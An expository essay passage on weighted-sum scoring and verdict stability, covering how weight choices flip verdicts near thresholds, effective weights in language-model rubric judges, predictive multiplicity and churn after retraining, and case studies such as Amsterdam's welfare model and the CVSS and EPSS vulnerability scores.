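Even when two sets of totals have a correlation of 0.97, many verdicts can differ. Suppose that the totals follow a normal distribution and half of all cases pass. Weights of (0.7, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.5) then give opposite verdicts in about 7 per cent of cases. If only the top tenth pass, about 16 per cent of the cases that pass with one set of weights fail with the other.

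Almost all of these cases lie near the threshold. When half of all cases pass, a case that clears the threshold by a tenth of a standard deviation under one set of weights has roughly a one in three chance of failing under the other. The chance falls to about 1.5 per cent for a case that clears it by half a standard deviation, and to less than one in 100,000 for a full standard deviation.

The four cases in the claim checker all have totals between 5.9 and 6.4, so their results depend on the weights. If each criterion gets a third of the weight, case 1 drops from 6.1 to 5.3 and fails, and case 2 rises from 6.2 to 7.0 and overtakes case 4.

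Asudeh and Jagadish's claim that a small change of weights may significantly alter a ranking and Dawes's claim that near-optimal weights produce almost the same output can both be true. Dawes is describing how well two sets of totals agree over all the cases, while Asudeh and Jagadish are concerned with the position of each case.

Remus and Jenicke told Dawes that correlation was the wrong measure because misclassifying a patient or turning away a good student does harm. He replied that most social choices involve picking the best of several options, and that correlation reflects such rankings well. His reply is weaker for a system with a fixed threshold, where the harm also depends on which kind of error the weights produce. A designer can find the cases whose verdicts might change by recomputing the totals with slightly different weights.

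### Scores in small whole numbers

If precise weights add so little, designers can use numbers that people can add in their heads. Doctors have long used such scores. CURB-65, for example, gives a patient with pneumonia one point for each of five warning signs.

Developers have often made such scores by fitting precise weights and rounding them. But rounding each weight separately can produce a worse set than searching for whole-number weights from the start. RiskSLIM, a method by Berk Ustun and Cynthia Rudin, searches for a short list of criteria with small whole-number weights that together fit the data best. FasterRisk finds approximate solutions to the same kind of problem more quickly.

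Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents*, went further and gave every rule a weight of 1. In their system, AgentScore, a language model proposes rules such as "this measurement has fallen by at least 15 per cent". The model receives summary statistics but no patient records. A conventional program tests each rule on patient data and discards those that predict too little or overlap too much with rules already accepted. The language model then checks whether the remaining rules make medical sense and assembles a short checklist, which the program tests again.

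They compared methods on eight tasks using hospital data, such as predicting death or a long stay. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome gets a higher score than one who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Method | Weights | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | precise | 0.72 |
| AutoScore | whole numbers | 0.72 |
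| AgentScore | 1 for every rule | 0.71 |
| FasterRisk | whole numbers | 0.68 |
| RiskSLIM | whole numbers | 0.66 |
| Optimal Checklists | 1 for every rule | 0.62 |

On average, AgentScore scored only 0.01 lower than logistic regression, which fits a precise weight for each criterion. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights, because AgentScore could construct new rules from the raw measurements, while the methods it beat had to choose among features prepared in advance. But AgentScore and Optimal Checklists use the same weights and their scores differ by 0.09, so the choice of rules seems to have mattered more than the precision of the weights. This fits Dawes's view of where expertise is useful.

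AgentScore also lost by more than the average on some tasks. A decision tree, in which each question depends on the previous answer, scored 0.85 to AgentScore's 0.79 on kidney injury, and 0.69 to 0.63 on chronic lung disease. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues acknowledge that they don't expect a checklist to consistently beat more flexible models.

They defend the sacrifice on practical grounds. They showed 18 clinicians from six countries pairs of scores from AgentScore and FasterRisk, and asked them to assume that both predicted equally well. The clinicians found the AgentScore checklist easier to use at the bedside in 71 per cent of the comparisons, and would have preferred to adopt it in 81 per cent. The checklist still needs a threshold. The program chooses the one that maximises the share of sick patients caught plus the share of healthy patients cleared, which treats the two shares as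 equally important.

### What a weighted sum cannot represent

Dawes's results require that a higher score on each criterion point towards the same outcome whatever the other scores are. The criteria may interact as long as this holds. In an experiment with ellipses, each ellipse's value was the sum of the products of its three features taken in pairs, so each feature's effect depended on the other two. Equal weights still achieved a correlation of 0.97, because more of any feature always meant a higher value.

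If the direction of a criterion changes, no choice of weights will help. Suppose a system grades answers to questions. A long answer is good unless the user asked for a brief one, and a short answer is good only if the user did. Let a be the weight for "the answer is long", b the weight for "the user asked for brevity", and t the threshold:

| Long answer | Brevity requested | Total | Should it pass? |
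|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | a | yes |
| no | yes | b | yes |
| yes | yes | a + b | no |
| no | no | 0 | no |

The first two rows require a and b each to be at least t, so a + b must be at least 2t. The last row requires t to be above 0, so 2t is larger than t. The third row's total is therefore above the threshold, and the answer passes when it should fail. A more flexible model, such as a decision tree, can get all four rows right, but the designer of a weighted sum has to notice the problem and add a criterion such as "the length suits the request".

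In raw text and images, almost everything depends on context in this way. The word "safe" supports a claim in one sentence and contradicts it after "not" in another, and a dark pixel means nothing without the pixels around it. Giving each word or pixel its own weight therefore works badly for most judgements about meaning. The material first has to be turned into criteria, which the doctors did with the biopsies and a trained model can now do. Rudin made a related point in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), arguing that complex models often have no significant advantage over simple ones when the data already consists of meaningful features. Once a trained model has scored criteria such as the reliability of a source, a weighted sum may be good enough to combine the scores.

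### Nominal and effective weights

A criterion's nominal weight is the number in the file. Its effective weight is its actual influence on the result, which also depends on how much its scores vary. Dawes compares an applicant who has a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3 with one who has 680 and 3.7. If an admissions office adds the two numbers, the first applicant wins by 753.3 to 683.7. The nominal weights are equal, but the test scores of serious applicants range from 500 to 800 and their grades from 3.0 to 4.0, so the grades have almost no effect. If the office rescales both ranges to run from 0 to 1, the second applicant wins by 1.30 to 1.13. Dawes therefore calls it nonsensical to weight such criteria equally without standardising them first.

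Scaling changed the result of one study he reviews. Libby asked 43 loan officers to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, and most of the officers did better than formulas fitted to their own judgements. Goldberg noticed that some of the financial ratios had very skewed distributions. After he rescaled them, 72 per cent of the formulas beat the officers they imitated.

The same problem arises when a language model supplies the criterion scores. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied systems in which a language model grades responses against a rubric, or written list of criteria, by answering yes or no on each one. The criterion score measures how much more probable "yes" is than "no", on a logarithmic scale. The paper calculated the gap between the average score of responses that actually satisfy a criterion and the average score of those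 that don't. A criterion's effective weight in the total is its assigned weight multiplied by this gap.

If two criteria each have a weight of 0.5 and their gaps are 0.9 and 0.3, satisfying the first adds 0.45 to the total on average and satisfying the second adds 0.15. Their effective weights are therefore 3 to 1, even though their nominal weights are equal. With Mistral-7B, a small open language model, as the judge, the gaps on the PointRubric data set averaged 22 with a standard deviation of about 9, so unequal influence was normal.

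Fan and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, which is to equalise the gaps. They shifted and rescaled the scores using correct labels, which a working system would not have. They then counted how often the totals ranked a whole group of responses in the right order, from most criteria satisfied to fewest. They repeated the test with a larger judge, Qwen3.6-27B, and on a harder data set, RubricHub-6, whose labels came from a model's review instead of human annotation.

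| Judge | Data set | Groups ranked correctly before | After equalising the gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | PointRubric | 75.30% | 70.26% |
| Mistral-7B | RubricHub-6 | 14.87% | 12.39% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PointRubric | 84.89% | 79.14% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | RubricHub-6 | 36.99% | 21.95% |

Accuracy fell every time. To explain this, Fan and colleagues break the difference between two responses' totals into three parts. The first depends only on how many more criteria one response satisfies. The second comes from the unequal gaps, and the third is noise, meaning variation in the scores unrelated to whether a response satisfies the criterion. Equalising the gaps removes the second part but can increase the third. Suppose the noise is about 0.3 on both criteria in the example. Dividing by the gaps leaves noise of 0.33 on the first criterion and 1.0 on the second, which is as large as the difference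 between satisfying the criterion and failing it. The criterion the judge assesses poorly now has as much influence as the one it assesses well.

Unequal gaps are harmless, or even helpful, when the better response is the one that satisfies the criteria with wide gaps. On PointRubric, Mistral-7B's scores ranked 99.00 per cent of such pairs correctly, compared with 86.44 per cent of pairs in which the gaps favoured the worse response.

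Fan and colleagues also compared three sources of weights on a separate part of PointRubric. The official weights, supplied with the data set, are 3 for "hard" criteria and 1 for "soft" ones. The learned weights come from a small neural network, trained on labelled cases, that takes the scores for each prompt and assigns each criterion a weight. The table shows the percentage of groups in exactly the right order for several ways of converting the scores before adding them up.

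| Judge and form of score | Equal | Official | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, raw | 75.82 | 75.82 | 76.20 |
| Mistral-7B, yes or no | 30.71 | 32.05 | 32.82 |
| Mistral-7B, probability of yes | 74.47 | 74.47 | 75.05 |
| Mistral-7B, clipped | 80.23 | 79.85 | 81.65 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, raw | 81.57 | 80.81 | 81.38 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, yes or no | 56.81 | 58.54 | 62.00 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, probability of yes | 81.38 | 80.42 | 81.96 |
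| Qwen3.6-27B, clipped | 81.00 | 81.38 | 82.92 |

A fifth method, which compares responses in pairs, brought the total to ten comparisons. The official weights did worse than equal weights in four of them and the same in two, even though the correct order in this experiment was itself calculated with the official weights. Even somebody who knew exactly how much each criterion should count would have gained little by entering those weights, because the unequal gaps changed their effect. The learned weights did better than equal weights in nine of the ten comparisons, but most of the gains were under two percentage points. Learned weights also need labelled cases, and Fan and colleagues warn that they are prone to overfitting.

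The form of the score mattered much more than the weights. Reducing Mistral-7B's scores to yes or no cut accuracy by more than half, partly because it produced many ties.

### Counting the same thing twice

Correlations between criteria also change effective weights. Suppose a system gives equal weights to three standardised criteria. The first two measure nearly the same thing, with a correlation of 0.9, and the third is uncorrelated with both. Each of the first two then has a correlation of 0.87 with the total, while the third has a correlation of only 0.46. To give all three the same correlation with the total, the designer would need weights of about 0.26, 0.26 and 0.49.

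In *Ratings and Rankings: Voodoo or Science?* (2013), Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli studied five composite indicators (indices that combine many statistics), including the Human Development Index and two university league tables. They measured each component's importance by how much of the variation in the index it could account for alone. In many cases, this was very different from the importance the developers had stated. Correlations between the components often meant that no set of positive weights could achieve the stated importance.

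A checklist can count the same measurement twice even when every rule is worth one point. AgentScore produced a checklist for predicting death among people with cystic fibrosis, based partly on how much air a patient can breathe out in one second, as a percentage of the expected amount. One rule gives a point for a result of 50 per cent or less, and another gives a point for 30 per cent or less. A patient at 28 per cent gets two points from that measurement alone, which is enough to be classed as high-risk. This may well be medically sound, but it gives very poor lung function an effective weight of 2, which a reader could easily miss because each rule is listed as worth one point.

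### Offsetting and vetoes

In a weighted sum, a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another, even when it shouldn't. Suppose the claim checker gives a claim from a site that often invents stories a 2 for source reliability and 10s for directness and corroboration. The total is 1.0 + 3.0 + 2.0 = 6.0, and the claim passes.

The designer could raise the reliability weight to 0.6 and divide the other 0.4 between directness and corroboration. The claim would then score 5.2 and fail. But a claim with a perfectly reliable source and scores of 0 for everything else would score 6.0 and pass. A larger weight penalises a bad source more, but it also gives more credit to a good one.

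A veto separates the two effects, because the designer can keep the original weights and add a rule that any claim with a reliability below 3 fails whatever its total. A softer alternative is to raise each criterion score to the power of its weight and multiply the results. The claim would then score 2^0.5 × 10^0.3 × 10^0.2, or about 4.5, and fail, while a claim with a score of 6 on every criterion would still get 6. A score of 0 on any criterion would make the result 0.

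Vetoes make a system depend heavily on the accuracy of single scores, but one extreme score can change a ranking even without a veto. In one group from the experiments by Fan and colleagues, a response that satisfied three of six criteria should have ranked above another that satisfied only one. Qwen3.6-27B gave the better response −6.25 and the worse one −4.125 on a criterion that neither satisfied. This difference reversed the order even after the researchers had capped the high scores.

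Their remedy was to clip the scores at both ends. For each group of responses, it sorts all the scores into a low cluster and a high cluster, takes the median of each, and moves any score outside the two medians to the nearer one. In this example the lower limit was −3.75, so both scores rose to −3.75 and the order was right again. With equal weights, clipping raised the share of groups ordered exactly right from 75.30 to 77.22 per cent for Mistral-7B on PointRubric, and from 36.99 to 42.12 per cent for Qwen3.6-27B on RubricHub-6. The benefit came mainly from the upper limit, since clipping only the high scores got 1,004 of all 1,964 rankings right and clipping at both ends got 1,007.

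The researchers also used the totals as rewards for training Mistral-7B to write. On a writing test scored from 10 to 100, the model got 43.3 before training, 45.8 after training with raw scores and 52.2 after training with clipped ones. Every criterion had the same weight throughout.

SpamAssassin's developers keep every fitted score below the threshold for a similar reason. Clipping limits the effect of any one extreme score, while a veto lets a single low score decide the case. Which is better depends on whether a very low score usually indicates a real flaw or a scoring mistake. If the claim checker mistakenly gives some reliable sources a score of 2, a veto will reject every claim that relies on them, however strong the other evidence is.

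## What happens to verdicts when a constant is edited, and when a model is retrained?

### An edit, worked through

Suppose the owner of the claim checker decides that it favours established outlets too much. She moves 0.1 of weight from source reliability (R) to corroboration (C), so the weights become 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The weight on directness (D) stays the same, so each total changes by 0.1 × (C − R).

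| Case | R | C | Old total | Change | New total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 3 | 6.1 | −0.5 | 5.6 | now fails |
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 6.2 | +0.5 | 6.7 | still passes |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 5.9 | −0.8 | 5.1 | still fails |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | 6.4 | +0.1 | 6.5 | still passes |

Only case 1 flips. The owner can also predict some verdicts on claims she has never seen. Scores run from 0 to 10, so the edit can't change any total by more than 1.0. A claim with an old total of 7.0 or more will still pass, and one below 5.0 will still fail. A claim that scores 0 for reliability and 10 for both other criteria rises from 5.0 to 6.0 and passes, so she may want to add a veto before she makes the edit.

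She also has to decide where the extra weight comes from. If she raised C to 0.3 and left R at 0.5, the checker would become more lenient as well as changing its priorities, because no total would fall and most would rise. Case 3 would reach exactly 6.0 and pass, although corroboration is its weakest point.

The owner can compute the effect of an edit in advance and, if nothing else has changed, attribute every flipped verdict to that edit. She can also undo it exactly, because applying the old constants to the same scores gives the old verdicts. However, undoing an edit doesn't retract what people have published in the meantime, and she can only estimate how many future claims will score between 5.0 and 7.0.

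Other software may also depend on the totals. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues warn from their experience as engineers at Google about "undeclared consumers", programs that use a system's output without its owner's knowledge. If a newsroom tool sends an alert for any claim above 6.5, the edit triggers an alert for case 2, and the owner's comparison of verdicts won't reveal it.

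### Refitting correlated criteria

Refitting a model sets its constants from the data. When two criteria are strongly correlated, the data provide a lot of information about their combined weight but little about how to divide it. Suppose two standardised criteria each have a true weight of 0.3, and someone estimates the weights from 100 cases in which the outcome varies around its predicted value with a standard deviation of 1. If the correlation between the criteria is r, the standard error of each weight (its typical error from one sample to the next) is about 1/√(100 × (1 − r²)).

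| Correlation | Standard error of each weight | Chance that a given weight comes out negative | Standard error of the two weights' sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.1% | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.23 | 10% | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.71 | 34% | 0.10 |

If two criteria have a correlation of 0.9, one refit might give them weights of 0.5 and 0.1 and the next 0.1 and 0.5, with almost the same verdicts. In about one refit in ten, a given criterion would count against the cases that satisfy it, unless the fitting program limits the weights as SpamAssassin's does.

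The split does no harm while the correlation lasts. Sculley and colleagues note that many learning methods credit two correlated inputs equally, or even credit only the non-causal one, which makes the system brittle if the correlation changes. In the claim checker, reliable sources may be the ones whose stories other outlets confirm, so a refit could put most of the weight on corroboration. If unreliable sites then begin to copy one another, their claims will look well corroborated and start to pass.

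Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, give a real example. They used records of US defendants that the news organisation ProPublica had collected for its investigation of COMPAS, a commercial risk score, and fitted weighted sums to predict who would be arrested again. The first model in the table makes the fewest errors on the training data. The second is the most accurate model that gives one particular person the opposite prediction. The third changes as many predictions as possible while making at most one percentage point more errors on the training data. These are a few of their weights:

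| Criterion | Most accurate | One person's prediction reversed | Most predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 25 or under | 0.5 | 10.3 | 7.7 |
| Female | −16.3 | −9.7 | −7.6 |
| At least two prior offences | 16.4 | 19.8 | 7.4 |
| At least five prior offences | 16.6 | 10.1 | 7.8 |
| Errors on new cases | 33.4% | 33.4% | 34.5% |

The first two models are equally accurate and make almost the same predictions, but youth hardly matters in the first and matters more than sex in the second.

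### Equally accurate weights, different verdicts

The third model shows that verdicts can also change a lot. Marx and colleagues use the term predictive multiplicity for when several models perform almost equally well but disagree about individual cases. They measure it in two ways. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that would change if the designer switched to any one competing model. Ambiguity is the share of cases for which at least one competing model gives a different prediction.

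Their simplest illustration has the same structure as the earlier example of long answers and requests for brevity. It has 100 cases, 25 of each of four kinds, and no weighted sum can get more than three kinds right. Four models tie for best at 75 per cent accuracy, and each gets a different kind wrong. Any two of them disagree on 50 cases, so the discrepancy is 50 per cent. For every case, one of the four models gives the wrong verdict, so the ambiguity is 100 per cent.

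When competing models could have an error rate up to one percentage point higher than the best model's, discrepancy on the ProPublica data was 17 per cent and ambiguity was 44 per cent. Across eight data sets on rearrest and failure to appear in court, ambiguity ranged from 4 to 53 per cent. Ambiguity also differed by race. In the data on rearrest for violent crime, the choice of model could change the prediction for 72.9 per cent of African-Americans and 37.2 per cent of white people.

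An ordinary refit will usually change fewer verdicts than this, because Marx and colleagues searched for the competing models whose verdicts differed most. When they instead fitted 1,100 models by a standard method with different settings, discrepancy fell to 7 per cent and ambiguity to 10 per cent. But these lower figures cover only the models that one method produces.

If only two verdicts are possible, two models can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so the share of disagreements also can't exceed the sum of their error rates. This limit is 32.7 + 33.7 = 66.4 per cent for the defendants, and 10 per cent for two versions of the claim checker that each get 5 per cent of claims wrong.

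Multiplicity is a weaker argument against retraining than it may seem, because a person whose prediction flips after a refit already had a prediction that depended on a nearly arbitrary choice. Freezing the weights would only have made that choice permanent. Freezing does, however, treat people who apply in different months alike. Marx and colleagues recommend reporting both measures alongside the error rate, and suggest that when predictions for a person conflict, designers might use the favourable one.

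Comparing verdicts can also miss disagreements. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) shows that models with identical yes-or-no predictions may assign conflicting probabilities. If one version of a claim checker gives a claim a probability of 0.82 and another gives it 0.97, both accept it at a threshold of 0.8. If a publisher later raises the threshold to 0.95, only the second version will accept the claim.

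### What retraining changes

Retraining can change the criterion scores as well as the weights. Sculley and colleagues call this problem "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If the values of one input shift, the retrained model may use all the other inputs differently. Changing the training settings or the selection of data can have the same effect.

Fixed constants limit some of the effects of retraining. Retraining the model that supplies R, for example, leaves the weight of D at 0.3. But suppose that the model has always scored sources one point too high and that the owner chose the threshold of 6.0 based on those scores. When a retrained model corrects the mistake, cases 1, 2 and 4 each lose 0.5 points, which leaves them at 5.6, 5.7 and 5.9, and all three fail. Sculley and colleagues warn that improving an input can harm the system that uses it. They suggest keeping a frozen version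 of the input until someone has checked the new one, although the frozen version may go out of date and somebody has to maintain both.

The usual measure of how much an update changes is churn, the share of cases whose verdict differs between the old version and the new. Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, in *Launch and Iterate*, explain why accuracy alone says little about it. Call a case a win if the update corrects it and a loss if the update spoils it. With two possible verdicts:

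gain in accuracy = wins − losses

churn = wins + losses = gain in accuracy + 2 × losses

Suppose a new model raises accuracy from 90 to 91 per cent. At best, it keeps every correct verdict and fixes the old model's errors in 1 per cent of cases, so churn is 1 per cent. At worst, it fixes all of the old model's errors, which are 10 per cent of cases, but makes new errors in another 9 per cent, so churn is 19 per cent. The change in accuracy is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to work out churn.

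*Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation* (2018) reports that retraining a neural network can change its predictions, even after a minor change or none at all. According to *Locally Adaptive Label Smoothing for Predictive Churn* (2021), the causes of this churn include the random starting values of the network's parameters, the random selection of examples at each training step, data preparation, and hardware. By contrast, repeating the same calculation with the claim checker's constants gives the same total.

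*On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) proves that two models are less likely to disagree about a case the more confident they both are. Churn after retraining therefore tends to affect doubtful cases, much as an edit affects cases near the threshold. However, the owner of the claim checker could guarantee that no total of 7.0 or more would fail after her edit, but nobody can guarantee the equivalent for a retrained network without testing it.

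### Failures that an accuracy test misses

Developers normally test a retrained model on cases they set aside from the same source as the training data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) argue in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that this test often can't distinguish a sound model from an unsound one. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many different models that do equally well on such cases. Which model it produces may depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed, the number that starts the computer's sequence of random choices.

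They distinguish this from a more familiar problem, in which the training data lead a model to learn the wrong pattern. One model for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks did predict the diagnosis in the training data, so a second model trained on the same images would probably learn to use them as well. With underspecification, the data fit both the right pattern and several wrong ones, and each training run may produce a model that relies on a different one. A team could therefore retrain a model that worked well, see the same accuracy as before, and deploy a flaw that the old version didn't have.

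D'Amour and colleagues trained models for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records, varying only choices that didn't affect accuracy on the ordinary test. They then ran stress tests, which measure behaviour that the ordinary test doesn't. Some stress tests compare groups of people, some use data that differ from the training data in a known way, and others alter a single detail that shouldn't affect the output and check whether it does. The models' results on these tests varied in all four fields. A stress test for a claim checker might replace a newspaper's name with that of an equally reliable one, which shouldn't change the score.

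### Amsterdam's welfare model

Between 2019 and 2023, Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project, and Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that worked on the story, published its analysis of the city's data. The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 characteristics, such as assets and earlier benefits, and excluded nationality, gender and age. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home.

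The model was an "explainable boosting machine", which adds up a learned contribution from each characteristic, so staff could see what had raised a person's score. The city tested the first version on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and investigators checked those it flagged without any consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first version:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
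|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Of those flagged, share flagged wrongly | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Share of the whole group flagged wrongly | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Of those who needed no investigation, share flagged | 25.86% | 43.88% |

The third row is the product of the first two. A flag on a non-Dutch applicant was more likely to be right, but the model flagged so many non-Dutch applicants that, as a group, they still faced more wrongful investigations. The city had to choose which row to equalise, and it chose the third to spread wrongful investigations evenly.

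The city then reweighted the training data, changing how much each past case counted during training, and retrained the model. It did not edit any scoring weights. Among people who had needed investigation, it made those with a non-Western nationality count for less and those with a Western one count for more. It did the reverse among people who had not needed investigation. The new version wrongly flagged people in both nationality groups at almost the same rate, and in an internal test it was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers.

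In 2023 the city tried this version on nearly 1,600 live applications, and the bias returned in the opposite direction.

| Who decided | Groups flagged wrongly more often |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers, before the model | Dutch nationals; women |
| First model | non-Dutch nationals, by about 30%; non-Western nationals, almost twice as often; men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | little difference by nationality |
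| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch nationals; women, by 22% |

The model also flagged more people than the old process, though it was meant to flag fewer, and it was no better at finding applications that needed investigation. The city ended the pilot in November 2023. It estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a consultancy.

Nobody has established why the bias reversed. The pilot involved different applicants from the earlier test, and the city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation. With fewer than 1,600 applications, chance may also account for part of the difference between men and women. The sources also disagree about how the pilot worked. The Pulitzer Center article says that a caseworker reviewed each application alongside the model, whereas Lighthouse Reports says that the model replaced the caseworkers' screening, leaving the city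 with nothing to compare it to. The system's public entry in the Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, says that an enforcement officer checked the model's label. It also says that the pilot ran from April to July, while Lighthouse Reports says that it ran from June to August.

The excess of flags is easier to explain. More than half of the training cases had needed investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of recipients, so a threshold of 0.56 was probably too low for ordinary applicants. Lighthouse Reports points out that raising the threshold would have fixed this easily. The city therefore had a constant it could edit to address one of its two problems, but not the other. It also could not reproduce its original division of the data into training and test cases when it reran parts of the analysis for the journalists.

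Retraining to help one group had already affected another before the pilot began. Full-time parents who needed no investigation were more likely than other people to be flagged by the first model, and the gap widened after the reweighting. Editing a constant can also have side effects. For example, moving weight from R to C harms any group whose claims have reliable sources but little corroboration. With an edit, though, the owner can list the affected claims beforehand.

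### A formula and a trained model for software flaws

Security teams face more newly reported software vulnerabilities than they can fix at once, and two public scores help them decide where to start. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10 using a formula with published constants. In version 3.1, the constant for the attacker's route is 0.85 for attacks over a network, 0.62 for attacks from an adjacent network, 0.55 for attacks that need local access and 0.20 for attacks that need physical contact with the device.

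If a flaw is easy to exploit over a network and requires neither an account nor a user's help, the exploitability part of its score is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 3.89. If the attacker gains full control of the affected component, the impact part is about 5.87. The sum is 9.76, which the formula rounds up to 9.8. If the same flaw required physical contact, the exploitability part would drop to 0.91 and the score to 6.8.

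Publishing the constants lets readers reproduce these scores exactly and criticise the formula, but it doesn't explain why local access is worth 0.55. CERT/CC, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, criticised CVSS in 2018 and began work on an alternative. One of its objections was that nobody had justified the formula, either formally or with data.

The constants aren't permanent either. Heartbleed, a flaw discovered in 2014 that let attackers read web servers' memory, scores 5.0 under version 2 of CVSS and 7.5 under version 3. The two versions use different constants and also describe the flaw differently, with the loss of confidentiality "partial" in version 2 and "high" in version 3. A new version of a formula can therefore change criterion scores and weights together, much like retraining, but anybody can still calculate both results and find the cause.

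The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that somebody will exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. GitHub (2024) began to display it beside entries in its vulnerability database. The first version of EPSS was close to a fixed formula. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* reports that it had only 16 variables because its designers wanted it to work in a spreadsheet. In 2022 they replaced it with a machine-learning model that used over 1,000 variables, and in March 2025 they released the fourth version.

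EPSS suits retraining because the outcome it predicts can eventually be observed. *Introducing EPSS Version 4* (Jacobs, 2025) reports evidence that attackers exploit about 12,000 vulnerabilities every month, so EPSS's developers can check old predictions and learn from the errors. No such outcome could show the correct severity of a flaw, because severity depends partly on how bad it is to lose confidentiality compared with, say, access to the system. A flaw can also be severe and still attract no attackers. If EPSS predicts exploitation better than CVSS does, that shows little about whether trained models are better than constants in general, because CVSS doesn't estimate the probability of exploitation.

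The first two versions of EPSS make a fairer comparison, since both predicted exploitation. Jacobs, who helped create EPSS, calls the second a strong improvement. But the second version had many more variables and a different kind of model, so the improvement can't be credited to either change alone.

Retraining also causes problems for users who act on a cut-off, such as fixing everything above 10 per cent, because a new version may move a vulnerability across the cut-off when nothing about the vulnerability has changed. Phoenix Security's *EPSS V4 is coming, prepared?*, a vendor's preliminary look at the fourth version, found that most scores moved only slightly. Even small shifts can move many vulnerabilities across the cut-off if many scores lie near it.

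### Errors that no edit can reach

The strongest reason to retrain is that a weighted sum depends only on a case's criterion scores. Suppose two new websites were not in the reliability model's training data, and the model gives both a 4. One is a careful local newspaper and the other invents its stories. Each publishes a claim with a D score of 6 and a C score of 5, so both claims get 2.0 + 1.8 + 1.0 = 4.8 and fail. Any other weights would also give the two claims equal totals, so no edit or refit of the weights can accept the newspaper's claim and reject the fabricated one.

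If someone retrains the reliability model on examples of both kinds of site, it might give the newspaper an 8 and the other site a 1. The totals would then be 6.8 and 3.3, and the original weights would give the right verdicts. If the scores come from a language model, a developer can likewise retrain it on further examples (fine-tuning). The owner could correct the two R scores by hand, but she would have to repeat this for every new site.

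Frozen models also become less accurate as spammers invent new tricks and newspapers change owners, so a reliability score that was accurate three years ago may no longer be. Editing the weight is the right fix when people have changed their minds about how much reliability should count. If they haven't, but the reliability scores are wrong, editing the weight will correct some verdicts by accident and make others wrong.

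### Keeping unwanted changes down

Software developers use regression tests to check that an update hasn't broken something that used to work. For a verdict system, this means storing cases with known answers and running every new version on them. Suppose a retrained claim checker is tested on 200 claims. It corrects 12 of the old version's errors but gets 8 claims wrong that the old version got right. Accuracy has risen by 2 percentage points, and churn, the share of verdicts that changed, is 10 per cent. The owner should read the 8 new errors and check whether they have something in common. Sculley and colleagues recommend calculating results separately for different slices of the data. If 6 of the 8 are medical claims, for instance, she may prefer the old version.

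The apparent gain could also be luck. A fair coin would give at least 12 heads in 20 tosses about a quarter of the time. Cormier and colleagues calculate how many of the changed verdicts must be wins before the improvement is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level:

| Changed verdicts checked | Wins needed | Losses allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 100 | 59 | 41 |
| 1,000 | 527 | 473 |
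| 10,000 | 5,083 | 4,917 |

The owner can easily find changed verdicts by running both versions on any number of unlabelled claims, and people need to judge only the claims on which the versions differ. With higher churn, people must judge more of these claims to show that the new version is better. In the example of accuracy rising from 90 to 91 per cent, about 10 judgements are enough if churn is 1 per cent. If churn is 19 per cent, people will have to judge almost 1,000 claims, because only 10 in every 19 changes correct an error.

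Developers can also limit churn during training. One method that Cormier and colleagues propose changes the answers that the new model learns from. The correct answer is +1 for a true claim and −1 for a false one. If the old model was right about a claim, the new target is a mixture of the old model's output and the correct answer. With equal shares, a true claim that the old model scored at 0.6 gets a target of 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8. If the old model was wrong, the method ignores its output and scales down the correct answer, for example from 1 to 0.5. Giving the old model a larger share reduces churn but makes the new model slower to learn useful changes.

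*Churn Reduction via Distillation* (Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2021) shows that training a new model to imitate the old one is equivalent to training it under a limit on churn. A designer can therefore treat the limit as a policy, such as "no more than 3 per cent of verdicts may change", and use imitation to apply it. A related method trains two networks side by side, and each learns from the other's predictions. *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation* (2018) reports that this method cut the average difference in predictions between two rounds of training by 35 per cent on a data set from the advertising company Criteo.

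A limit on churn preserves the old model's mistakes as well as its correct verdicts. Amsterdam retrained its model to change whom it flagged, and a tight limit would have preserved the bias against migrants. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) therefore concentrates on negative flips, the cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Its method keeps both models and chooses between their answers in each case based on each model's confidence.

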